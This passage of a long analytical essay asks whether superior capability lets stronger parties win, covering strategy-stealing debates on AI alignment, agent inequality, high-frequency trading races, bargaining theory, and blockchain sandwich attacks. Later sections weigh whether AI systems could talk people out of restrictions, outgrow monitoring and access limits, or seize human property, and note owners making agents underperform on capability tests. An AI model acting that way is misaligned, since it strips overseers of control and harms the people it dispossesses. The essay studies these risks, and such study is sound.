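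He concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough for people to act as if it were, while studying how it could fail. He added that a large majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy when it can stop the minority from doing harm. That is reassuring about the 99% case, but it relies on people acting together, which the symmetry argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

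### Whether an obedient AI can compete

Christiano hoped to build AI systems that follow their users' short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct the system. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI, objected in the comments that such a system might lose to one that plans freely for the long term. People make mistakes, and a system that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. People may fail to see the value of a technology or a strategic position until a rival has it.

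Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", or better still, "acquire influence that I can use later", than to "start a car company". The user would not have to know which resources were worth having, because the system would learn this in training from an even more capable AI, whose judgements would take account of everything unaligned systems knew. If the user expected rivals' resources to prove more useful, the system would serve the user best by pursuing the same ones.

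Wei Dai answered with the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person knows the AI is getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every decision to another AI that plays purely to win. Wei Dai also suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the system would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano said the narrower designs were meant as steps in training, and that the system people eventually used would be more capable.

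A chess player gives up little by delegating the moves, because everyone agrees in advance what counts as winning. In politics or business, people often work out what they want as they go along. They could hire help capable enough to match the rival, but they would then need a way to check that a plan they couldn't have devised, and might not follow, was still leading to an outcome they wanted. Christiano's reply depends on solving this problem, and Wei Dai's example does not show that it can't be solved.

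### Values that put their holders at a disadvantage

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked what would happen if people did solve it. He expects AI systems eventually to outperform humans at almost all work, but does not think this alone means human values must lose. A parent who hires a security guard decides the purpose of the work the guard does. People might likewise direct AI systems far more capable than themselves.

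Carlsmith is concerned that agents with some goals are harder to compete with than others. Strategy-stealing works well against an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, because the AI needs to gather resources before it can make paperclips. Someone who wants those resources for human happiness can gather them in the same way and act differently only when using them. But Carlsmith also imagines "locust-like" agents that value nothing except consuming resources and spreading as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A competitor who wanted to use the galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying the resources they were competing for.

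He distinguishes this from an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less and could benefit from an agreement. Locusts have no reason to agree to slow down, because they want to burn the resources. Stopping them might require powerful central control, which is itself dangerous. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence would be easier than attack in space, which would let other agents keep what they had already settled. On that estimate, leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value.

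Nobody knows whether agents like these will ever exist. Christiano raises a more ordinary version of the problem, in which a competitor gets ahead because it has no scruples about how it acquires resources. The majority could copy it only by giving up scruples they want to keep, so they would have to agree to restrain it instead.

### AI agents for ordinary people

Christiano's argument assumes that people have AI systems as good as their rivals'. In *Agentic Inequality* (2026, revised in August), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues consider whether ordinary people will have such systems. They focus on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with considerable autonomy, and define agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may result from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. The paper gives two reasons why agents differ from earlier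 technologies. An owner of many agents is more like the head of a large workforce than someone with a better tool, and agents can compete directly with one another on their owners' behalf.

*Availability* is whether someone can use an agent. An agent may be legally on sale but unavailable to someone who cannot afford it, does not speak a language it supports, or lacks the skill to set it up. Access to the underlying AI model is not enough, because an agent also needs software and connections that let it act.

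*Quality* includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, what other systems it can use, and how it tends to behave. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning ability and access to other systems to matter most for inequality. Reasoning ability could improve without access, for example if cheaper computing gave everyone a clever agent but a few companies still controlled the databases and payment systems it needed.

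*Quantity* is how many agents someone can run. A company with a thousand agents can try a thousand approaches to a problem at once, or search a market while it negotiates. Quantity can partly make up for low quality, especially if the agents differ, but near-identical agents duplicate more of each other's work as their number grows.

The weaker side can already hire some of this capability, as when an Ethereum user's wallet routes a trade privately. But a hired agent may need the cooperation of the company it is supposed to bargain with. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, explain that online platforms can block agents or degrade their access, often secretly, and can sue developers who get around the blocks. They think a preliminary ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points to an emerging standard that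 would require an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be free to use it through an authenticated agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms. Without such a right, the stronger side could decide whether its customers have help.

For people who can't afford a good agent, Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency". It would treat access to agents as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something useful to people whatever else they want from life. Everyone would be entitled to an effective agent, "even if others can deploy more powerful or more numerous systems". A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones. They don't settle which option to choose or how good the minimum would have to be, but they warn that relying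 on a single provider could weaken competition.

### Whether a guaranteed minimum helps

Whether a weaker agent puts its user at a disadvantage depends on what the agent is for. If it finds a benefit its user is entitled to and fills in the forms, the user gets the money no matter how good anyone else's agent is. But an oversubscribed school has a fixed number of places, so when one family gets a place another misses out, even if every family's agent writes a better application.

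The contest of effort from the previous section gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose an agent of quality 10 makes each dollar its owner spends go ten times as far as it would without an agent. If only the richer side has such an agent, the weaker side wins one time in eleven. The government then gives everyone an agent of quality 5, which the richer side ignores because it has a better one. Finally, the richer side replaces its agent with one of quality 50.

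| Quality of the two sides' agents | Weaker side wins | Weaker side keeps, after spending | Stronger side keeps, after spending | Spent on the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against 10 | 9% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| 5 against 10 | 33% | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 5 against 50 | 9% | 1% | 83% | 17% |

The last three columns show shares of the prize's value, rounded. The public agent helps a lot at first, even though it is only half as good as the rival's, but the benefit disappears once the rival's agent improves another tenfold. In such contests, a guarantee of a fixed level of quality would therefore need frequent revision, and a guarantee of a fraction of the best available quality would become more expensive whenever the best agent improved.

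The public agent also raises total spending on the contest from 17% to 44% of the prize, because both sides have more reason to fight when they are more evenly matched. The weaker side gains about 10% of the prize's value, while the stronger side loses about 38%. The difference is spent on the contest, which is wasteful unless the effort produces something useful, as research might.

In many tasks, extra quality probably won't help in proportion, although the model assumes it always does. Sharp and colleagues suggest that if the gains from better agents taper off, a "good-enough tier" may serve for most basic uses even though the best systems keep an advantage. For example, an agent that knows the law and writes a clear letter may contest a wrong charge on a phone bill as well as a brilliant one. A public minimum would then bring people close to equality without matching the most expensive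 agents.

Another possible remedy is to match agents by ability, as chess tournaments often group players by rating. An agent would carry a credential showing how well it had performed in standard tests, and a marketplace would pair it with agents of similar strength. In their revised paper, Sharp and colleagues call for tests that pit agents of different capability against each other. A credential would need similar tests, though they do not propose matching itself. Matching directly addresses relative quality, so it could help where a guaranteed minimum would not.

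Matching agents by ability would be hard to enforce, however. The owner of a strong agent would have a reason to make it do badly in the test, and a credential for one agent would not show that a thousand copies were working behind it. Matching also requires a choice of opponents. A marketplace with many buyers and sellers could pair them by ability, but a tenant negotiating with a landlord cannot switch to a landlord with a weaker agent. The marketplace or the law would then have to make the landlord use a weaker agent or give the tenant a stronger one.

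## The view that rules and the freedom to walk away decide

A third view is that greater capability helps only when the rules reward it and the weaker side has to take part. The fastest trader gains nothing from speed if the exchange treats orders that arrive close together as simultaneous. A brilliant negotiator can't get much out of someone who has an equally good offer elsewhere. The weaker side doesn't become faster or cleverer, or learn anything new, in either case. Support for this view comes mainly from bargaining theory and the design of financial exchanges. Writers on artificial intelligence have also applied it to a future in which AI systems do nearly everything better than people, where it is much harder to test.

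### A race that comes from the rules

On most stock exchanges, traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and anyone can accept an offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a trader can win a trade by being a microsecond (a millionth of a second) earlier. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed this rule for the money that trading firms spend on speed. They studied two investments that track the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could profit from the gap. Faster machines shortened the typical gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

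Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares, offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01 when they are worth $10.00. The extra cent is its margin. A related price then jumps, and everyone watching can see that the shares are now worth $10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its stale offer, while nine other firms send orders to buy at $10.01. If all ten firms are equally fast, its cancellation arrives first one time in ten. Otherwise it sells at $10.01 and loses $40, so its expected loss is $36.

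The market maker knows everything its rivals know, at the same moment, and is as fast as any of them, but it usually loses because any one of nine rivals can beat it. Its ordinary customers pay for these losses. With one such jump for every ten ordinary purchases of 1,000 shares, the market maker earns $100 in margins between jumps and loses $36 of it in the race. Across the world's stock markets, these races are worth about $5 billion a year, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021).

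Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then find the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. Every trade in the batch would take place at that price.

Under this system, the market maker's cancellation only has to arrive before the interval ends. Being 100 microseconds slower than its rivals matters only when the jump comes so late in the interval that their orders arrive in time and its cancellation does not. With an interval of 100,000 microseconds, that happens for one jump in a thousand.

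If the stale offer survives until the auction, all nine rivals want the same 1,000 shares, since each would profit at any price below $10.05. Arriving early doesn't help, so they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to about $10.05. The market maker receives that price and loses almost nothing. It would lose the full $40 only if a single rival got in and faced no other bidders. Its expected loss is therefore at most 4 cents per jump, compared with $36 before.

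Collecting orders into batches would not prevent front-running without the single price. Ethereum also batches transactions into blocks, but their order within a block still matters, so traders can profit from front-running.

### What happened when exchanges slowed trading down

The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions for years, with batches lasting 5 to 5.2 seconds, according to The Trade. In March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give investors more information before they traded.

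Researchers disagree about the result. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) found that after the switch, the number of shares on offer more than doubled, rising four- or fivefold for the most heavily traded companies, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. A difference-in-differences analysis compared the change in Taiwan with the change over the same period in shares that did not switch. It found instead that market makers displayed fewer shares, charged more, and lost more to traders who acted on fresher information.

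The second finding is more convincing. Taiwan switched in the middle of a crash that had cut its market's value by $340 billion in two weeks. Trading would probably have become cheaper under either system as the panic faded, so a fair test has to compare Taiwan with markets that went through the same recovery. Citadel Securities also makes money as a fast market maker, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, Taiwan's batches lasted about 50 times as long as the ones Budish and his co-authors suggested, so neither result shows exactly what much shorter batches would do.

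Other exchanges have kept continuous trading but added a deliberate delay, known as a speed bump. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. A delay that applies to everyone does not change who arrives first, so it would not have saved the market maker in the example, whose cancellation would also have been delayed. The delay helps customers who ask IEX to keep their orders in line with the current market price, because IEX watches prices on other exchanges without the delay and can update those orders before a fast trader reaches them.

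A speed bump can also delay only orders that accept somebody else's offer, as on Toronto's Alpha exchange from 2015. The delay gives market makers time to cancel stale offers. But they can also use it to withdraw offers when they see a large investor buying on other exchanges, so the shares on display are gone before the investor can buy them. This type of delay moves the advantage from one group of fast traders to another, and slower investors may gain little from it.

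### What a better alternative is worth

In the earlier example of a contest with an entry fee, knowing the rival's strength helped the entrant only because they could stay out. The freedom to refuse matters even more in bargaining, because it affects the terms of a deal as well as whether one is made.

Consider a worker and an employer who can produce 100 together, in thousands of dollars a year. The worker could earn *d* elsewhere, and the employer could make *e* without the worker. The surplus from working together is 100 − *d* − *e*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the two sides would settle on the pay *x* that maximises the product of their gains:

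(*x* − *d*)(100 − *x* − *e*).

He proved that this is the only rule to meet four reasonable conditions. One is that the two sides leave no possible gain unclaimed, and another is that bargainers in identical positions do equally well. Later economists added a number α, between 0 and 1, for how strong a bargainer the worker is. It can stand for skill or for patience. The two sides now maximise

(*x* − *d*)^α (100 − *x* − *e*)^(1−α),

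and setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = *d* + α(100 − *d* − *e*).

So the worker gets the value of the alternative plus a fraction α of the surplus.

Nash's solution assumes that any improvement in the alternative strengthens the worker's position. Models in which the two sides take turns making offers often give a different answer. If the worker would do better by staying than by leaving, the employer can ignore a threat to leave. The alternative then matters only when it beats what the worker would have got anyway. This table compares the two approaches when the employer has no alternative:

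| Worker's alternative | Bargaining strength (α) | Pay under Nash's solution | Pay if empty threats don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 44 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 65 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |

The worker in the second row is no more skilled than in the first, but earns about 20 more under either approach. Matching the employer's bargaining skill, as in the third row, raises pay by 16 or 20, depending on the approach. Under Nash's solution, each extra dollar the worker could earn elsewhere raises pay by 1 − α, so the worst bargainers gain most from a better alternative. The gain is 70 cents for this worker and would be 90 cents for one with an α of 0.1.

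The employer can improve its position in the same way. Suppose it could make 40 by replacing the worker with an AI system. Under Nash's solution, the pay in the first row falls from 44 to 32, even if the employer never buys the system. The worker may know exactly why the offer is lower, but this knowledge helps only if it leads to a better job.

### Trading with something that is better at everything

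According to the theory of comparative advantage, people could still gain from trade if AI systems were better than them at every kind of work, because even a very productive partner has limited time. Economists usually trace the theory to David Ricardo in 1817.

Suppose an AI system can write ten programs or prepare ten lessons in an hour. A person can prepare one lesson in an hour but needs ten hours to write a program. If they trade one lesson for half a program, the person gets the half program for one hour of work instead of five. The AI system's owner gains too, because the system spends three minutes writing half a program instead of six minutes preparing a lesson.

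In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith uses this reasoning to argue that people could keep well-paid work even if AI could do all of it better. His argument depends on a limit specific to AI, such as a shortage of computing power or a cap on the land and energy that data centres may use. Without such a limit, anyone in the example could rent another hour of the AI system for 50 cents. A lesson would then cost 5 cents to produce, and nobody would pay a person more than that for one just as good.

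The theory of comparative advantage explains who should do which task, but not how much they will earn by doing it. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* made this objection, and noted that 78% of people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.) *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. No economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages high enough to live on.

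In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guessed in January 2025 that there was about a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. His estimate covers only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

Much therefore depends on what people own. Under the theory, each side gets at least as much as it could produce by itself, but someone who has no land, tools or energy can't produce anything alone. A farmer who owns a field can refuse a bad price and eat the crop. A tenant farmer may lose the field if a data centre offers the landlord a higher rent, and everyone who buys food may then have to pay more for it. This can happen without anyone breaking a law or deceiving anyone. The landlord, meanwhile, would become richer. In Nash's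 terms, owning land or energy gives people an outside option that doesn't depend on the value of their work.

### Capability and power

How long people could keep such property would depend on how much power AI systems had. In their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that intelligence is different from power, which they defined as the ability to modify one's environment. By this definition, a highly intelligent system has little power if it can't spend money, operate machinery or act without approval. People who use AI as a tool also become more powerful.

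In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI systems' power "are (and should be) external to those systems". A system could not remove such limits by improving its own design. They therefore recommend auditing and monitoring AI systems, and giving each one only the access its task requires. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction.

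In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger and doctor Scott Alexander replied that people hand over access much faster than this view suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to make clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. He also argued that the outside limits are partly officials and institutions that a very capable system could influence. He thought monitoring and restricted access would work while AI was close to human ability, but compared using them on more capable AI to using a good password against a national intelligence agency.

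*AI is not normal technology* (2026) adds that intelligence and power have historically gone together. The most powerful people aren't usually the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI system could hire both people and other AI systems. The essay also notes that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes".

The two sides also disagree about persuasion. This matters because a system that could talk people out of a restriction would not need to break it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive in debates than a human opponent when it could tailor its arguments to the individual. The experiment doesn't quite refute the prediction,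 because changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't turn into power by itself. But the replies give good reasons to expect people to grant systems the access they would need, because each doctor or government department that grants more access benefits immediately. External limits will hold only if somebody has the authority and the motive to enforce them.

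### Whether capable AI systems would respect property

Even powerful AI systems might have reasons to leave people's property alone. If they were much better than people at earning money, they could get rich through trade and avoid the losses and danger of a fight. They would also want protection from one another, and a system that helped take people's savings would weaken the rules that protected its own. Newer systems would make them obsolete too, so they might want laws that protect the obsolete. Similarly, societies don't confiscate the wealth of people over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day.

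The strength of this argument depends on how much AI systems already own. Suppose they care only about their expected wealth. If they own 99% of all wealth and people own 1%, seizing the rest would raise their share only to 100%, so they would do better to leave it alone if the attempt carried more than a 1% chance of losing everything. If they own 10%, seizing the rest would be worthwhile unless that chance was above 90%. The argument is therefore more reassuring about a distant future in which people own comparatively little than about the period before it, when people would still own most things. However, people would also be better able to defend their property in that earlier period.

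The argument also assumes that AI systems couldn't weaken people's property rights without weakening their own. The removal of the Cherokee is a reason to doubt this. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but in 1838 the federal government forced most of the Cherokee to leave. White settlers took over the land without losing confidence in their own titles. The Cherokee lost their land even though they had understood what Georgia wanted and had won their case. AI systems could likewise agree on rules that protected older AI systems but not people.

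Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems might never form a single group with a shared interest in excluding people, because they would have different goals and owners, and some might depend on human customers or care about people. This is possible, but people would then be relying on divisions among the systems that people might not be able to maintain. People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the rules, by being outbid for land and energy or by losing political arguments about taxes.

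### When the stronger side writes the rules

The main objection to this third view is that the stronger side may choose the rules or take away the weaker side's alternatives. Capability would then still decide the contest, but at an earlier stage.

Stock exchanges are a mild example. They are in the best position to end the race for speed, but they earn money from it by selling fast data feeds and renting out space for traders' computers beside their own machines. Batch auctions would make both services worth less. Investors who dislike the race can send orders to IEX, but it has attracted only a few per cent of American share trading.

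Employers can reduce their workers' options more directly, with a non-compete clause that stops people from joining a rival firm. If such a clause cut the worker's alternative in the table from 50 to 20, pay under Nash's solution would fall from 65 to 44, although neither side's skill would have changed. The worker might understand the clause perfectly when signing it, so a law that made the employer explain it would be less useful than one that made it unenforceable.

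Contests over rules do differ from the contests that the rules govern. Being microseconds faster doesn't help in a parliamentary debate that lasts two years, and a billionaire has one vote like everyone else. Strong parties also often want different things, as pension funds and high-speed traders do. On the other hand, lobbying resembles the contests of effort described earlier, in which a side with four times its rival's costs won only a fifth of the time. The weaker side also has to organise. If a rule costs each of a million people $10, none of them has much reason to fight it, while a handful of firms that share the $10 million have a strong reason to defend it.

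Alternatives can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. A customer who prefers a human bank clerk can use one only while enough other customers do the same, because the bank will close the branch once most of them have switched to an app. Something similar could happen with work if firms that relied on people gradually lost business to firms that relied on AI. Workers would still be free to turn down a bad offer, but they would have fewer and fewer other employers to go to.

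## How much faster traders take from people who know about them

The market maker in the earlier example knew its offer was out of date but still lost nine races out of ten. Stock exchange records show how often such races happen and what they cost. Blockchain records cover ordinary users whose trades attract front-running bots, and show what those users did afterwards and how well more private ways of trading protected them.

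### Finding the losers of a race

Ordinary market data leave out most of what happens in a race. If one firm buys 1,000 shares at an out-of-date price, the data show the purchase but omit requests that arrived a moment too late to change anything, such as other firms' attempts to buy the same shares or the market maker's attempt to withdraw the offer. The exchange does have a record of these requests, because it sends each loser a message saying that its request came too late.

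Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted races on the London Stock Exchange using the exchange's message records. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had required the exchange to hand over all 2.2 billion messages about the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, for 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network recorded when each message arrived, after which the sender could not speed it up.

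The authors counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them was trying to trade. The others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first.

The last condition depends on how quickly a firm could react to another firm's message. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to respond. Two messages less than about 180 microseconds apart were therefore probably both responses to an earlier event, such as a price change on another market. The paper calculates this window separately for each race and caps it at 500 microseconds.

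Coincidence can explain only a few of the races. If messages had arrived at random, an average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest London-listed companies, would have had two relevant messages within 500 microseconds of each other three or four times a day. The average share actually had 537 races a day, or about one a minute.

### The market maker who cancels too late

The winner of a race most often beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the exchange's equipment processed the second message to arrive before the first. Races for the average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races and also had most of the losses, so even the fastest firms often lost.

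About 30% of races included an attempt to cancel a quote, but a cancellation came first in only about 10% of all races. This implies that in roughly a fifth of all races, a trader tried to withdraw a quote and someone else's order succeeded first. These are the clearest examples of losing despite accurate beliefs, because the trader had noticed that the quote was out of date and chosen the right response, but acted a few microseconds too late.

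Most traders whose quotes were at stake did not try to cancel in time. The six fastest firms tried in about 35% of the races in which they had a quote, and other firms in about 8%. Including later attempts raises the second figure only to 13%. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that by the time a slower firm realises its quote is stale, it has already been notified of a trade against it, so there is nothing left to cancel. If so, these firms were uninformed because they were slow, like the bidders described earlier who had to commit before a price moved. The researchers could not confirm this explanation, and some of the quotes may have belonged to traders who weren't paying attention. The study therefore measures losses to faster traders, whether or not the people who lost knew what was happening.

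Speed helped firms avoid having shares taken from them in races, but only slightly reduced their losses when it happened. The six fastest firms lost about £1.70 on every £10,000 of shares that others took from them, and the rest lost about £1.93.

### Who pays, and how much

The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner. Market makers cover their losses in these races by charging their other customers more, as in the earlier example. The London figures fit this account, since market makers lost money on trades in races and made a small profit on other trades.

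For trades outside races, the extra cost came to about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An investor who bought £10,000 of shares paid roughly £3.20 to trade immediately, about 53p of it because of the races. Ending the races would have reduced that total by about 17%. Someone saving for retirement would hardly notice, according to the paper, but a fund that traded £1 billion of shares would save about £53,000.

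The earlier figure of $5 billion a year comes from applying the London rate to share trading worldwide in 2018. The total ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages had to be, and how many traders had to take part, to count as a race. The estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile and trading heavy, was about $7 billion. The estimates don't account for differences between countries' exchanges, and they leave out futures, currencies and government bonds, where similar races occur.

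The data are 11 years old, but recent work still depends on them. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, uses London figures for how common races are because Chicago's public data omit failed attempts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) also warns that data showing only the winners understate the competition. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) repeats the $5 billion estimate and cites research on dark pools, private trading venues that take their prices from public exchanges. In that research, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades made at out-of-date prices. None of this shows whether the worldwide total has since grown or shrunk.

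### How a sandwich attack works

A stock exchange race starts when a price moves somewhere else. In a sandwich attack on a blockchain, a bot profits from the price movement that the victim's own trade causes, by buying just before the victim does and selling just afterwards.

Many blockchain exchanges hold a pool of two tokens and let anyone swap one for the other. In the simplest design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade, apart from fees, so each purchase of a token raises its price for the next buyer.

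Suppose a pool holds $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, and someone wants to spend $20,000 on tokens. With nobody interfering, they would get 19,608. A bot that sees the order in the mempool can instead do the following:

| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | What the trader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot spends $10,000 | 1,010,000 | 990,099 | 9,901 tokens |
| Victim spends $20,000 | 1,030,000 | 970,874 | 19,225 tokens |
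| Bot sells its 9,901 tokens | 1,019,602 | 980,775 | $10,398 |

The victim gets 383 fewer tokens, about 2% of the purchase, and the bot makes $398. If the pool charged a 0.3% fee on every trade, the bot would make about $336. The bot would also have to pay to have its trades placed just before and just after the victim's in the block.

A bigger first purchase would earn the bot more, but the victim can limit its size. Users of these exchanges set a slippage tolerance, which is how much less than the quoted amount they will accept. With a tolerance of 2%, the victim's trade fails if it would bring in fewer than 19,216 tokens, so the bot can't spend much more than $10,000. With a tolerance of 0.5%, it could spend only about $2,500 and would make about $100 before fees. But a low tolerance also makes the trade fail more often when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

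Knowing about the bots therefore helps this victim more than it helps the London market maker. Someone who understands the attack can lower the tolerance, trade in a larger pool or avoid the mempool, none of which requires speed. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes an unprotected trade from March 2025, in which a trader tried to exchange 220,000 USDC for USDT, two tokens that are each meant to be worth a dollar, and received about 5,000 after a sandwich attack. Even a 50% tolerance would have cancelled the trade.

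Sandwich attacks are also common. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, found an average of more than one attack for every two Ethereum blocks. Ethereum now adds a block every 12 seconds.

### What victims do next

If people learn from being attacked, they should start to protect themselves. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, used transactions from November 2024 to February 2025 to follow 36,205 Ethereum addresses after their first sandwich attack in the public mempool. Within 60 days, 13,473 of them (37%) sent a transaction privately for the first time. The share was higher after repeated attacks and exceeded 54% after the seventh.

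The study attributes this to learning, but it did not compare victims with similar people whom no bot had attacked. Private routing was spreading quickly overall, from about 32% of all Ethereum transactions in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025, so some victims would have switched without being attacked, perhaps because their wallet changed its default setting. People who have suffered seven attacks also trade a lot, and frequent traders may be more likely to try new tools.

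Other results suggest that many victims never realised what had happened. Many made another transaction on the same day, often within hours. Victims who switched to private routing had lost about as much as those who didn't, but if people had noticed their losses, we would expect those with bigger losses to be more likely to switch. A sandwich attack is easy to miss because the trade still goes through at a price within the victim's set limit. So we can't assume that all of the 63% who did not switch knew about the bots and carried on.

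### Comparing public and private trades

Mancino and Rezzoli also report how many swaps were public and how many were private in November and December 2024, along with the number of sandwich victims in each group. They don't calculate attack rates, but their counts make it possible to do so. The authors took their initial labels from a data service called ZeroMEV, then confirmed an attack only if they could match the bot's purchase before the victim's trade with its sale afterwards. The private total falls much further than the public one when only confirmed victims count:

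| | Public swaps | Private swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All swaps, including victims' | 3,654,050 | 8,773,080 |
| Labelled as victims | 137,886 | 19,813 |
| Labelled victims per 10,000 swaps | 377 | 23 |
| Confirmed victims | 123,030 | 3,126 |
| Confirmed victims per 10,000 swaps | 337 | 4 |

Bots attacked public swaps about 17 times as often as private ones based on the labels, and about 94 times as often based on confirmed attacks.

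Private and public swaps come from different traders making different trades, so the factors of 17 and 94 don't show how much a person would cut their risk by switching to private routing. Many private swaps come from professional firms and bots, whose trades leave little for a sandwich attacker to take. Public swaps probably include more from people who use their wallet's default settings, including a generous slippage tolerance. If those people switched to private routing and changed nothing else, they might still be easier targets than the professionals.

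The difference in raw rates could also understate how well private routing protects people, if private swaps tend to be larger. People with large trades have the most to gain from hiding them, and large trades are the most tempting to attack.

Errors in the data add to the uncertainty. Heimbach and colleagues searched the same months with a different method and found substantially fewer private attacks. They put this down partly to outages in the archive that Mancino and Rezzoli used to identify public trades. A public trade that the archive missed would have looked private. Correcting the error would make private routing look even safer, but it would not make the two groups of traders more alike.

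### How protected trades are exposed

Heimbach and colleagues looked for sandwich attacks on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. Each blockchain either keeps pending trades out of public view or orders them in a way meant to prevent front-running. The Ethereum figure given earlier comes from this study and covers only private trades.

| Blockchain | Intended protection | Attacks found | How the trades were probably exposed |
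|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Only the next few block producers receive a trade | 28.0 million | Some block producers at first, later possibly trading apps |
| Tron | Trades run in order of arrival | 38,567 | Bots saw trades in the public queue and overtook them |
| Ethereum | Trades go privately to builders | 30,607 | Auctions that showed trades to bots |
| Base | A single operator keeps the queue secret | 1,889 | A software leak, and traders who were easy to predict |
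| Arbitrum | A single operator keeps the queue secret | 0 | – |
| Monad | Only the next few block producers receive a trade | 0 | – |

Solana had by far the most attacks, and bots there made $345 million after fees. Until March 2024, a company called Jito ran a service that held transactions for up to a fifth of a second before passing them to some validators, which produce the blocks, and let bots read them during the delay. While the service was running, half of all attacks were in blocks from validators with a disproportionate share of attacks. Jito closed the service, and Solana's main backers then withdrew their support from validators they suspected of helping attackers. By the end of 2025, the portion of attacks in blocks from validators with a disproportionate share had fallen to 2%, but bots were still making about 20,000 attacks a day.

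By then, the victims were concentrated among the users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up more than 37% of the victims, at least 13 times Axiom's share of trading. It's not clear whether the apps leaked their users' trades or their users bought obscure tokens in small pools, where attacks are most profitable. Almost all the Axiom victims' transactions carried a marker that was supposed to prevent front-running. But the marker only stopped a bot from getting ahead of a trade within the same bundle, a package of transactions submitted together through Jito, and most of the attacks showed no sign of using a bundle. Users who relied on the marker knew about the danger but misunderstood how far the protection went. They might have benefited from better information about the marker, but not about the bots.

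On Ethereum, many private trades pass through auctions in which bots bid for the right to trade immediately after a user. The user gets part of the winning bid, and the rules forbid sandwich attacks, but the bots need some information about the trade in order to bid. About 63% of the victims appeared in the records of at least one auction. One auction published a scrambled version of each trade's identification number, while another hid real trades among decoys and withheld some details. A bot that read both could scramble the second auction's numbers in the same way and look for matches, which would reveal the real trades. A third auction showed every detail, but only to approved bidders. The study found that all seven attacking bots probably belonged to one owner, but it could not prove that the owner got its information from any of these auctions.

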